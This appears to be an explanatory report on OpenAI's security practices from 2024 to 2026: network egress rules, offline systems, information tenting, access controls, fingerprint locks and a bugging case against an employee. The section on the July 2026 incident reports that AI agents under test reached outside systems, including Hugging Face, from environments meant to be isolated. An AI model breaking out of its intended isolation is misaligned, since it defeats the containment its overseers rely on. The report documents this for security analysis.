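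Outsiders also cannot check how well the egress rule worked. OpenAI wrote that a "leading third-party security consultancy" had tried to break into the research environment and that an internal team also tested it. The company did not name the consultancy or publish the results. It also deliberately withheld the details of how it detects theft, which is reasonable because a thief who knew what triggers an alarm could avoid triggering it.

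### Was the rule new in 2025?

The post appeared more than seven months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have been the reason OpenAI adopted the rule for its research environment. OpenAI also began tenting before R1's release.

The 2025 coverage was inconsistent about whether the deny-by-default policy was new. Dataconomy (2025) wrote that it "is now in place", which suggests a recent change. SiliconANGLE listed a "hardened" version of the approach among OpenAI's "new measures". McKay wrote that the company "operates under" the policy, which leaves its age open. McKay's site, Maginative, had already covered the 2024 post in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, which listed restrictions on egress traffic among the protections for weights. His article about the "lockdown" does not mention that post.

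Cryptopolitan used the phrase "deny-by-default egress policy" and linked the policy to protecting model weights. OpenAI had used the same phrase and given the same purpose in 2024, so the Financial Times's sources were probably describing the 2024 rule or an extension of it. The shared phrase alone would be weak evidence, because it is a standard term among security engineers.

OpenAI may well have strengthened the rule in the meantime, perhaps by applying it to office computers, shortening the allowlist or granting fewer exceptions. "Hardened" would fit any of these changes, but SiliconANGLE did not explain the word and may have chosen it itself.

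OpenAI's other statements from 2025 do not settle the matter. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for managing models with dangerous capabilities, called for divided networks and isolated workloads but did not mention an egress rule or offline systems. On 18 June 2025, less than three weeks before the newspaper's report, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* listed "egress controls" among its protections for weights. It did not indicate that the controls were new or give details that would allow a comparison with 2024.

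### What "offline" can mean

Strictly speaking, an offline or air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or to less trusted networks, but people also use these terms for looser arrangements. The table lists four degrees of isolation, from strictest to loosest.

| Arrangement | What the machine can reach | How data could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| No physical link | nothing | someone carries it out on a storage device |
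| Separate network | other machines on the same isolated network | as above, or through a machine that someone has also connected to another network |
| Private link | chosen services, by a route that avoids the public internet | through a chosen service that has its own internet connection |
| Filtered connection | approved internet destinations | through an approved destination |

A machine is offline in the usual sense only if it has no physical link or is on a separate network. A deny-by-default egress policy with an allowlist leaves a filtered connection, the loosest of the four arrangements. If the Financial Times described both the offline systems and the egress policy correctly, they must apply to different machines.

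The research environment that OpenAI described in June 2024 used private links and a filtered connection. It was not fully offline, because some of its programs could reach approved internet destinations. If OpenAI had moved its unreleased weights to a separate network by July 2025, that would have been a substantial change, more important than restating an egress rule it already had.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published on 3 May 2024, called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that understates the compromises needed for systems as connected as AI services. OpenAI preferred what it called flexible network isolation, which would let AI systems "work offline", meaning separated from the internet and other untrusted networks. By that definition, thousands of machines can be connected to one another and still be offline, as long as none of them can reach an untrusted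 network.

Such a cluster still needs administrators, who usually work through a separate management network. OpenAI wrote that this network would need similar protection. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled an administrator's computer might reach the isolated machines through the management network.

The people who spoke to the Financial Times may have used "offline" in OpenAI's sense, in which case they probably meant a separate network rather than computers with no network connection. McKay wrote of computers that "never connect to the internet", which would be true of either.

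### Which systems could be offline?

OpenAI itself gave the strongest reason to doubt a broad reading of the 2025 report when it wrote, in its May 2024 post, that nearly all the benefit of model weights to society comes from using them online. To answer a ChatGPT question, a server has to load the decrypted weights and accept a request from the internet. To develop new models, researchers have to load weights onto the research machines, and their credentials become another thing for an attacker to steal.

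OpenAI contrasted weights with two kinds of secret that their owners can keep offline. One is the master key of a root certificate authority, an organisation whose digital signature ultimately vouches for the identity of websites. The authority needs the key so rarely that it can keep it permanently offline, under guard and split among several people who must combine their parts to use it. The other is the key to a cryptocurrency holding, which the owner can keep in an offline "cold wallet" until they want to spend the money. Weights differ because a model needs them for every answer it gives customers.

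OpenAI therefore cannot have taken the working copies of its released models offline while it was still selling access to them. Cryptopolitan reported that "much of" OpenAI's proprietary technology was in offline environments, but that technology must have been something other than these working copies.

The argument is weaker for models still in development. Researchers need access to such a model, but in principle neither they nor the model needs the internet for most of the work. A company can copy the training data onto a separate network in advance and let researchers connect only from within it. In the same post, OpenAI suggested that such isolation might suit its "most sensitive workloads". Isolation is harder to arrange when the company is training a model to browse the web or use online tools.

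There are several plausible candidates for offline storage or work:

- finished models awaiting release
- archived copies of older models
- documents about training methods
- master keys for encrypted files
- training runs for the most secret projects

Reporters have not identified which of these OpenAI keeps offline, if any. "Offline systems" could mean backup drives in a safe or an entire training cluster, which would hinder researchers to very different degrees.

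Moving an archive offline does not protect another copy of the same weights that researchers are using on a connected machine, and a thief needs only one copy. Neither the newspaper's sources nor OpenAI has said which files have no online copy, so outsiders cannot judge the measure.

In May 2024, OpenAI proposed protecting weights that have to remain online by giving each AI chip its own cryptographic identity and keeping the weights encrypted until they reached an authorised chip. A thief who got the file past the firewall could not read it. OpenAI called the technology "nascent" and its success "far from given".

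The company also wanted guarantees that its cloud provider's engineers and technicians could not access the weights. An egress rule offers limited assurance against them because they work on the infrastructure underneath it. OpenAI presented all of these ideas as goals that would take research and investment, so the post is not evidence that it had achieved any of them by 2024 or by the time of the newspaper's report.

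### What the July 2026 incident revealed about isolation

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing in environments it had intended to isolate reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. The incident is the clearest public evidence that OpenAI's network isolation could fail. It came two years after the company described its egress policy and one year after the press reported a stricter one.

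The incident is evidence against the broadest versions of the 2025 story, in which OpenAI had cut its computers off from the internet altogether. It does not prove that the 2025 report was wrong. OpenAI could have kept some systems offline while its isolation of others failed, and in 2024 it had openly allowed for exceptions to its network rules. Neither Forlini nor OpenAI's August 2026 statement reports that any weights left the company.

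OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that immediately after the incident it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with potential access to the internet. Some research work therefore still had a possible route to the internet in July 2026. OpenAI then added network controls designed to prevent a single compromised program or supporting service from giving unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks.

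OpenAI reported that the stricter isolation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many training and evaluation runs for Astra, then an unreleased model, were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments. Such disruption helps explain why the company had wanted room for exceptions in 2024. Even after the incident, OpenAI described the new network controls as a way to isolate "higher-risk and untrusted workloads", so it was still deciding how much isolation each kind of work needed and had not taken all its research offline.

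## Information tenting, or limiting who knows about a project

Information tenting is the reported measure that addresses leaks from memory. It keeps most employees from learning a secret, so fewer people could leak it. Network controls that can block the transfer of a two-terabyte file can't prevent an engineer from revealing what they remember about how OpenAI trained a model.

### What a tent restricts

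A tent is a group of named employees, and only they may see one project's material and discuss it with each other. City AM wrote that the system walled off even senior staff from one another, depending on the project. OpenAI brings someone into a tent by "reading them in", which means formally admitting them to the project and telling them about it. None of the coverage identifies who decides on admission or describes what happens when an employee moves to other work.

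Tenting overlaps with several more familiar kinds of secrecy, including file permissions, which prevent anyone not on a list from opening a document. Unlike file permissions, tenting also applies to what two people say over lunch, though only they can enforce it there.

Tenting forbids some conversations between OpenAI engineers, even if they have both signed non-disclosure agreements. Those agreements oblige employees not to tell outsiders what they learn at work, but usually let them tell each other anything.

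Information tenting most closely resembles government classification, which is where the phrase "read in" comes from. In the United States, an official who wants to see a secret document must have a security clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a need to know that material. Agencies divide their most sensitive programmes into compartments and read people into each one separately. OpenAI's tents resemble these compartments but do not have the same legal backing. The company can dismiss or sue an employee who talks, and prosecutors can charge someone who steals trade secrets, but mentioning a project to a colleague is not a crime.

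### The Strawberry tent

Reporters have described only one tent in any detail, the one around o1, or Strawberry, in 2024. According to McKay, employees had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing the project in shared office space. SiliconANGLE wrote that tenting kept teams' code and data separate, as well as their conversations.

The complaint about having "everything or nothing" suggests that the early tent had only one level of access. An engineer who keeps the training computers running needs to know how many chips the project will use and for how long, but not how the researchers reward the model's answers. With only one level of access, OpenAI has to either keep the engineer out, which makes the job harder, or share the training method too.

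Under the partial access that OpenAI reportedly introduced later, the engineer learns only the schedule. This takes more work, because someone has to decide what each employee needs to know and everyone has to remember which parts of a project a colleague knows about. OpenAI made the change before the newspaper's report in July 2025, but nobody has said exactly when.

A later, better documented example of partial access involves outsiders. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its safety work from inside the company, as the blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Their access depends on "what each evaluation needs" and can include source code, training data and discussions with researchers. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and training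 records. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems. It told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except in a few categories. One was the architectures, or internal designs, of its models, which Anthropic considered especially likely to leak.

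Tenting did not keep the name Strawberry out of the press. The full headline of The Information's *OpenAI Shows 'Strawberry' AI to the Feds* also disclosed that OpenAI was using Strawberry to develop something called Orion. The use of the code name suggests that the article came out before OpenAI launched the model as o1. The leak may not have come from an employee, since federal officials had also seen the model. It was also fairly harmless, because a competitor can't build a reasoning model from its name and one of its uses. None of the coverage reports that o1's training method leaked before the launch.

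### How AccessManager grants access to files

OpenAI built a separate internal service, AccessManager, to control access to files and computer systems. Employees use it to request access to sensitive resources, according to OpenAI's June 2024 post on research infrastructure. The service applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires.

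Suppose a researcher needs to open the storage that holds a model's weights:

1. The researcher searches for the storage in AccessManager.
2. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI built into the service, suggests a role that would open it. A role is a bundle of permissions that the company can give to many people.
3. The request goes to the approvers whom the policy for that storage designates. For weights, more than one person has to agree.
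4. The researcher gets access for a fixed period. It then lapses unless someone renews it.

Employees who don't know which role they need often request a broad one that is sure to work but also grants access to much else. GPT-4 can suggest a narrower role, and because people still review the request, a bad suggestion doesn't grant access by itself. Multi-party approval prevents a thief who takes over one approver's account from simply approving their own request. OpenAI applied the same rule to the software that runs its research infrastructure, so a single employee could not quietly rewrite the controls.

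Expiry dates reduce the number of people who have access at any one time. If 200 researchers each need a file for 30 days a year, at different times, and their access expires after those 30 days, about 16 can open it on an average day. Without expiry dates, all 200 could open it by the end of the year.

The post describes a design but gives no figures for how much of the company used it. Later statements suggest that employees or programs still had more access than they needed. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", permissions that stay in force even when no one is using them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that OpenAI was using AI models to look for "overly privileged identities", accounts with too much access (Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, 2026).

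Former researcher Jasmine Wang told The Wall Street Journal that she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to an executive's email and still had it nearly a year later. OpenAI replied that it had no problem with the access itself. An expiry date would have removed this kind of leftover permission, but the example doesn't show that AccessManager failed, because an executive's inbox is not weight storage.

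### Why controls on files miss conversations

AccessManager can't stop people from sharing what they have read. A researcher who has read about a new training method can explain it to a friend on another team without any approver knowing. Expiry dates don't prevent this, because people still remember what they read after they lose access to the file. In the example above, only 16 people could open the document on an average day, but 200 would know what was in it by the end of the year.

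In 2023, a hacker got into an online forum that OpenAI employees used for confidential discussions. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that the hacker took details of how the company designed its AI from the posts but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The breach showed the limits of controls on files, since even perfect protection of the model weights could have left the posts exposed.

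A Reuters investigation of November 2026, carried by NDTV, reported that the material stolen in what appears to be the same break-in concerned GPT-4. OpenAI offered the reassurance that the hacker had accessed only company-wide channels on Slack, the messaging service its employees use for most of their conversations. If both accounts are right, every employee could read details of GPT-4's design.

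Tenting would have kept those details in a smaller channel if someone had also restricted access to the people in the tent. Much office conversation is now written down, so rules about who may discuss a project depend partly on the same software settings as rules about who may open its files.

### Fifty people or a thousand

The main argument for tenting is that a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that none of n people leaks it that year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

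If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of leaking that year, and one known to 50 people has a 4.9% chance. OpenAI had over 3,000 employees by the middle of 2025, according to *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay by an engineer who had just left after about a year there. A secret known to 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of leaking within the year.

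The chance of a leak also grows with time, reaching 22% over five years for the group of 50. Tenting is therefore much better at protecting a model until its release than at protecting a method permanently.

The 0.1% figure is invented, and nobody outside OpenAI could measure the real one. The other assumptions are also doubtful, and the result depends on them.

| Assumption | 50 people know | 1,000 people know |
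|---|---|---|
| Each leaks independently, with a probability of 0.1% a year | 4.9% | 63% |
| The same, but the 50 project members are ten times as likely to leak | 39% | 77% |
| People leak in groups of ten, all together or not at all | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Independent leaks, plus a 5% chance that an intruder takes everything | 9.6% | 65% |

In the second row, each project member poses a higher risk than the average employee, because project members understand the work best and competitors and foreign agents will try hardest to recruit them. Tenting still halves the risk, but most of what remains comes from people OpenAI can't exclude because they are doing the research.

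Leaks are not independent either. Ten friends on the same team may all be angry about the same decision, or all be loyal to the same manager. If the 1,000 employees fall into groups of ten that leak together or not at all, there are only 100 independent chances of a leak, and the risk falls to 9.5%. An intruder in the company's systems raises the risk, because a single break-in exposes the secret however few people know it. Including the chance of a break-in nearly doubles the risk for the group of 50 but barely changes it for the group of 1,000. Once a company has a small tent, it gains more from better computer security than from removing another ten people from it.

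The calculation is most misleading when a company counts the wrong people. Suppose OpenAI reads 50 people into a project, and one of them puts the design document in a shared store that 1,000 employees can open. The official list still has 50 names, but the risk of theft now depends on all 1,000 employees, because any of them could go looking for secrets or have a password stolen. The tent no longer helps against theft, though it still limits careless talk, because someone who never opened the document can't let its contents slip.

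The number of people who know about a project also grows as it approaches release, because more people have to test the model, run it for customers and prepare to sell it. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story "confused", according to The Wall Street Journal. Model designs were among the company's most closely guarded secrets at the time. Nobody has said how many employees knew about Astra's design, so we can't tell from the leak whether too many did.

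### The monorepo and the open channels

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single shared store. Anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The five also said that OpenAI had previously kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Some employees worried that a determined intruder could find crucial information there.

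Code can reveal a lot even without the model's weights. A training program may show how researchers mixed their data and scored the model's answers, and what they changed after an experiment failed.

The monorepo's size and disorder may once have given it some protection. If it held ten million lines and a skilled reader could read 1,000 an hour, reading it all would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. AI agents can now search through that much material, as Reuters pointed out, so a thief no longer needs to know where to look.

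OpenAI disputed how much the monorepo revealed, but not that it existed. The company said the monorepo did not contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. It said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. OpenAI also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five sources agreed.

The engineer's essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*, supports parts of both accounts. It describes a "giant monorepo", written mostly in Python, and a company that relied so heavily on Slack that the engineer received about ten emails in a year. It also mentions a handful of Slack workspaces with different permissions, so at least some conversations were restricted by mid-2025. The engineer called OpenAI "a very secretive place" and could not tell anyone in detail what they were working on, though it isn't clear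 whether "anyone" included colleagues. The essay never mentions tents, but it is still useful evidence because the engineer wrote from experience and did not depend on the Financial Times.

The two sides may also be describing different projects and different years. Reuters' sources gave no dates for the open research notes, and former employees tend to remember a company as it was when they left. OpenAI has an interest in describing its current practice. Its assurance about weights does not cover training code, and it said only that "much of" its most sensitive work was outside the monorepo, so some may have been in it. But if the "critical details" missing from the monorepo include model designs and training methods, a thief would have found less there than the five sources feared.

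OpenAI most likely tented a few projects, such as Strawberry, and left much of its other research open to anyone with access to the code. If so, SiliconANGLE overstated the extent of tenting when it wrote that OpenAI now developed its internal projects that way. Around 50 people may have been able to leak a project with its own restricted repository and Slack channel. Everyone who could read the monorepo could leak the work in it, and at a company of 3,000 that could easily have been more than 1,000 people.

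It also included anyone who could pose as one of those employees. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the monorepo, the firm told Reuters. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

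Independent researchers also told The New York Times that they had found bugs that let them view employees' internal communications (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Some of them may be the same people described in the other article, so the two articles may describe the same break-in. Either way, outsiders could reach shared code or read internal messages a year or more after OpenAI had reportedly tightened its controls. Restricting a repository would have kept an intruder out only if the stolen account lacked access to it.

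### What the secrecy cost

Tenting makes it harder to get help. Suppose one employee in 500 can solve a problem that a project runs into. If the team can ask 1,000 colleagues, there is an 86% chance that at least one can solve it. If it can ask only the 50 people in the tent, the chance is 9.5%. The same formula gives a small tent a low estimated risk of leaks. The real loss of help is smaller because OpenAI presumably chooses the 50 for their relevant knowledge, but it can't know in advance which outsiders would be useful.

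Research managers have a particular reason to dislike tenting, because they can't connect two projects if they've been told about only one. According to the engineer's essay, the best research managers at OpenAI connected many research efforts and combined them in a larger training run. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract researchers, who come from a field used to discussing its work. Secrecy can also get in the way of outside safety checks.

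There is much less evidence that tenting slowed OpenAI down. SiliconANGLE wrote that it had made work between teams harder and slowed development, and City AM that it had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Neither named a delayed project or gave a figure. Both were summarising the Financial Times, and the only complaint from its report that the coverage quotes directly is the one about having everything or nothing. The person who made that complaint also said that the problem had eased. OpenAI has said nothing about the drawbacks of tenting, although it was open about how network isolation hampered its research in 2026.

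OpenAI could still work fast. The engineer's team built Codex, the company's programming agent, in seven weeks in the spring of 2025. When they asked the ChatGPT team for help, two experienced engineers joined the next day. This suggests that secrecy had not stopped teams from collaborating, but Codex was a product launch, and nobody has reported that OpenAI limited who knew about it. A secret research project might have moved much more slowly.

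The essay also describes duplicated work, which its author attributed to a culture in which small groups start building without asking permission. Three or four teams had built early versions of Codex before the company chose to launch one, and the shared code contained about half a dozen libraries for the same few jobs. An outsider could easily mistake this for an effect of tenting, because one would expect teams that can't talk to each other to duplicate work.

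Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thought that the leaders of AI companies worried more about slowing down than about spies. In a post quoted by Reuters, he wrote that, with competition so intense, they "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was writing about security in general and gave no measurements. But if OpenAI's managers agreed, they had a reason to tent only a few projects and let everyone at the company use the rest of the code.

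## Fingerprint checks and physical security

Tenting does little good if anyone can walk into the room where a project's members are talking. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had installed fingerprint readers on certain rooms in its San Francisco office by July 2025 and tightened security at data centres. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The case is the most detailed public evidence of how OpenAI protected its rooms, although nobody has disclosed whether that room had a fingerprint reader.

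### How a fingerprint lock works

To enrol, an employee presses a finger on the sensor several times, and the software finds the points where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. It saves their positions and directions as a template. At the door, the software finds these points in a new scan and scores how closely they match the template. The door opens if the score reaches a threshold the company has chosen.

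Two scans of the same finger never agree exactly, because skin stretches and people press at different angles. Suppose similarity scores run from 0 to 100 and the door opens at a threshold of 60. An employee usually scores about 85, but one morning she has a cut on her finger, scores 55 and can't get in. Nearly all strangers score below 20, but a very rare one scores 62 and gets in. Raising the threshold to 70 would keep that stranger out but would also lock out more employees.

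The risk from strangers also depends on how many templates the software checks. If an employee taps a badge first, the software compares her finger only with the template linked to that badge. If she presents only a finger, the software compares it with the templates of everyone enrolled. Assume that 1 in 50,000 comparisons between different people's fingers wrongly reaches the threshold, and that 2,000 people have enrolled. A stranger with someone else's badge has a 0.002% chance of passing, while a stranger who presents only a finger has a chance of 1 − (49,999/50,000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.9%.

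| Templates compared | Stranger tries one finger | Stranger tries all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the badge holder's) | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 3.9% | 33% |

The last column assumes that each finger is an independent attempt and that the reader never locks the stranger out. Limiting the number of attempts therefore helps a good deal. Limiting who may enter also helps. If only 50 of the 2,000 employees may use a room, the stranger has to match one of those 50, and the chance with one finger falls to 0.1%.

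The accuracy of these percentages depends on the assumed rate, which varies with the sensor and the threshold. The July 2025 coverage does not describe OpenAI's fingerprint readers in enough detail to calculate the actual rate.

### What a fingerprint adds to a badge

A badge reader can confirm only that someone is carrying a valid badge. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in December 2023 so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China. The colleague could not have done this at a door that also checked fingerprints.

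Fingerprint checks would not have stopped the theft itself. Prosecutors said Ding had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account from a network Google had authorised him to use. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, the US Department of Justice announced.

Fingerprints are harder to steal than badges, but a patient thief can make a mould from a print left on a glass or door handle. Although the company can cancel a stolen badge the same day, it can replace a copied fingerprint only by enrolling another of the employee's ten fingers.

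An intruder may find it easier to exploit the procedure for employees whom the fingerprint reader wrongly rejects. If staff make 1,000 entries a day and the reader wrongly rejects 2% of them, staff will need another way in 20 times a day. If a receptionist then checks only their badges, a thief with a stolen badge can get in by saying the reader isn't working.

Tailgating, or following someone through a door they have opened, needs no equipment. Most office workers will hold a door for a colleague whose hands are full. A company can prevent tailgating with two doors that never open at the same time and space between them for only one person. The "security airlocks" that only Wilkins reported would do that.

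A fingerprint lock also checks only a person's identity, so it will open for an authorised employee even if she has come to hide a microphone.

### Which doors, and whose data centres?

Where fingerprint readers are installed matters more than how accurate they are. They can protect equipment and whatever is on the screens in a laboratory, or what people say in a meeting room. The July 2025 coverage does not specify which rooms had readers, when OpenAI installed them, or whether any office outside San Francisco had them.

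There is even less information on the data centres. Wilkins reasonably presumed that "physical security" meant guards, but it could equally mean cameras, fences or locked cages around the machines.

Whatever the tighter physical security involved, OpenAI had a good reason to want it. Firewall rules cover only data sent over a network, and a portable drive that can hold a 2-terabyte model fits in a pocket. Encryption helps if the thief doesn't also have the key.

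OpenAI did not control physical access to all the machines it used, either. In June 2024 its research environment ran on Microsoft's cloud service, so Microsoft's staff and contractors could reach machines that most OpenAI employees would never see. To tighten physical security there, OpenAI would have had to negotiate with Microsoft. None of the coverage says whether it did so or whether the Financial Times meant other buildings.

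### The recorder behind the television

On 13 October 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The defendant, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and permanent resident of the United States. He worked on the product team at OpenAI, which had hired him in July 2025, the month the press reported that it was vetting staff more closely. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

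The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* describes the criminal complaint in detail. On 30 September, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where the company's leaders met and briefed government officials. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it.

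OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated". The hardware was a hobbyist's circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, sold on Amazon for $24, so any sophistication came from how someone had modified it. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors say that Alfozan encrypted the card and altered the device so that it exchanged no data with the television. The television's USB port could still have powered it. Prosecutors also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build the device, including how to make it start recording when someone spoke.

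The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, which prosecutors say happened around 28 September. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him going in and looking behind the television on 5 October. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

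OpenAI said in October that it had no indication "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not mention conversations in the room, which a recorder would capture.

### What the recordings contained, and who wanted them

Prosecutors first described the recordings in November. They said they had found hundreds of audio files, totaling more than 160 hours, on Alfozan's personal laptop, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. The files allegedly covered dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also accuse him of photographing a confidential document with the terms of a deal.

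The recorder behind the television can't have produced all of this in the days before OpenAI found it. Even running nonstop from the start of 28 September to the end of 30 September, it would have recorded only 72 hours. OpenAI recovered no files from its card when it investigated. If the prosecutors' figures are right, Alfozan must have made many of the recordings earlier or with another device, and OpenAI didn't notice at the time.

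In October they also said that a member of the Saudi royal family had urged him on WhatsApp to come home and join a new AI initiative, and that he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after his arrest. They also allege that he was in contact with the Saudi communications minister. According to Antena 3, filings that predate the one about the recordings contain an accusation that he searched for internal information about a visit to OpenAI by officials from that ministry.

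None of this shows that he was working for a government. National Herald noted that the authorities had not publicly shown that any recording reached a government or that Saudi Arabia had directed him. Prosecutors later said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

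The defence has stressed that gap from the start. Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, said in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) that the charge came under a recording statute and had nothing to do with trade secrets or foreign agents. He called the allegations "wholly out of character". Alfozan's later lawyers have portrayed him as merely an overly curious tinkerer. Prosecutors had emphasised that a Saudi military official booked Alfozan's wife's flight out of the country after the arrest. His lawyers said the official was her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relayed The Wall Street Journal.

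Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the single charge on 6 November. Later that month a judge set his trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The defence plans to ask for a delay. If convicted, he faces up to five years in prison.

On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew, having refused him bail in October because he might flee. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. At the same hearing a prosecutor, Nick Parker, said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. Having such material is not the same as stealing it, and the charge has not changed, but it still may. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), relaying CNBC,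 says prosecutors objected that the request for release treated their investigation as complete.

### Would the 2025 measures have stopped it?

That door may not have had a fingerprint reader, so the case doesn't prove that the readers failed. ITHome describes the room as restricted, and prosecutors say that Alfozan had no right to be there. Both would be true of an unlocked room with a rule about who could book or use it.

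The evidence reported from the complaint weakly suggests that the room's door had no fingerprint reader. A fingerprint lock normally records who opened it and when, so investigators would have had a list of everyone who unlocked the room around 28 September. The reported evidence is instead footage from outside the room and from a camera that OpenAI added later. Still, Alfozan could have followed someone in, or prosecutors may have entry records that they haven't made public. His alleged visit on 5 October is harder to interpret, because OpenAI already knew about the recorder and may have left the room accessible to see who came back.

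A reader at the building's entrance would have made no difference, since he worked there.

The case is more directly relevant to tenting. If the allegations are true, someone outside the group permitted in the room heard dozens of meetings, even though no participant broke the rule about whom they could talk to. Prosecutors say discussions there often covered proprietary research and unannounced technical progress, but they haven't said whether the recordings include any tented project.

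The egress policy would not have helped either, because a thief can carry the audio out on a memory card without using the company's network. At 150 words a minute, 160 hours of continuous speech is about 1.4 million words, or roughly 9 megabytes of text, and the audio would take up a few gigabytes.

More ordinary precautions, such as a camera in the room, would probably have done more. OpenAI added a camera only after it found the recorder. Antena 3 reports that the device turned up in a routine check, so the company was already looking for recorders. How often it checked affects how long a recorder could stay in place. If every check is thorough and recorders are planted at random times, a weekly check leaves each one in place for three and a half days on average, and a monthly check for about two weeks.

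## Espionage, leaks and the screening of staff

Prosecutors have not established whom Alfozan's alleged recordings were for. His case would count as an insider threat regardless, because the term covers any harm from someone with legitimate access. OpenAI's reported staff vetting could catch some insiders and would miss others, depending on why they want a secret and whom they give it to.

### Four reasons to pass on a secret

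Imagine that an OpenAI engineer sends an outsider a document describing how the company trains its models. She could have at least four reasons.

- She may be spying for a state. In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence officer threatens her parents, who live abroad, and she sends the document to protect them.
- She may be taking the secret to a competitor. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, copied his employer's confidential files and set up his own AI company in China.
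- She may be leaking to the press. Someone told The Information about the design of Astra, and the source's name isn't public.
- She may be reporting a danger. Suppose the document shows that managers hid a failed safety test from the board, and she sends it to a regulator.

A foreign government or competitor that obtains OpenAI's secrets through an employee gains most if OpenAI never finds out. A leak to the press reaches every competitor at once, but OpenAI learns of it just as quickly. A report to a regulator may embarrass the company and still benefit the public. In all four cases the security team sees much the same evidence, a file that an employee opened and a message to someone outside, so it has to infer the motive from other clues.

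Vetting and tenting also work differently against each of them.

| Reason | Do checks on foreign ties help? | Does tenting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Spying for a state | sometimes, if the ties exist when the company checks | yes, the spy learns less |
| Taking secrets to a competitor | only if the competitor is foreign | yes, the employee leaves with less |
| Leaking to the press | no | yes for research projects, no for remarks to the whole company |
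| Reporting a danger | no | it makes a report less likely |

### What the American government warned about in 2024

On 24 July 2024, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and three other government offices issued a bulletin to technology start-ups, according to *NCSC and Partners Warn U.S. Emerging Technology Startups* (2024), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The centre is the part of ODNI that works against foreign spying.

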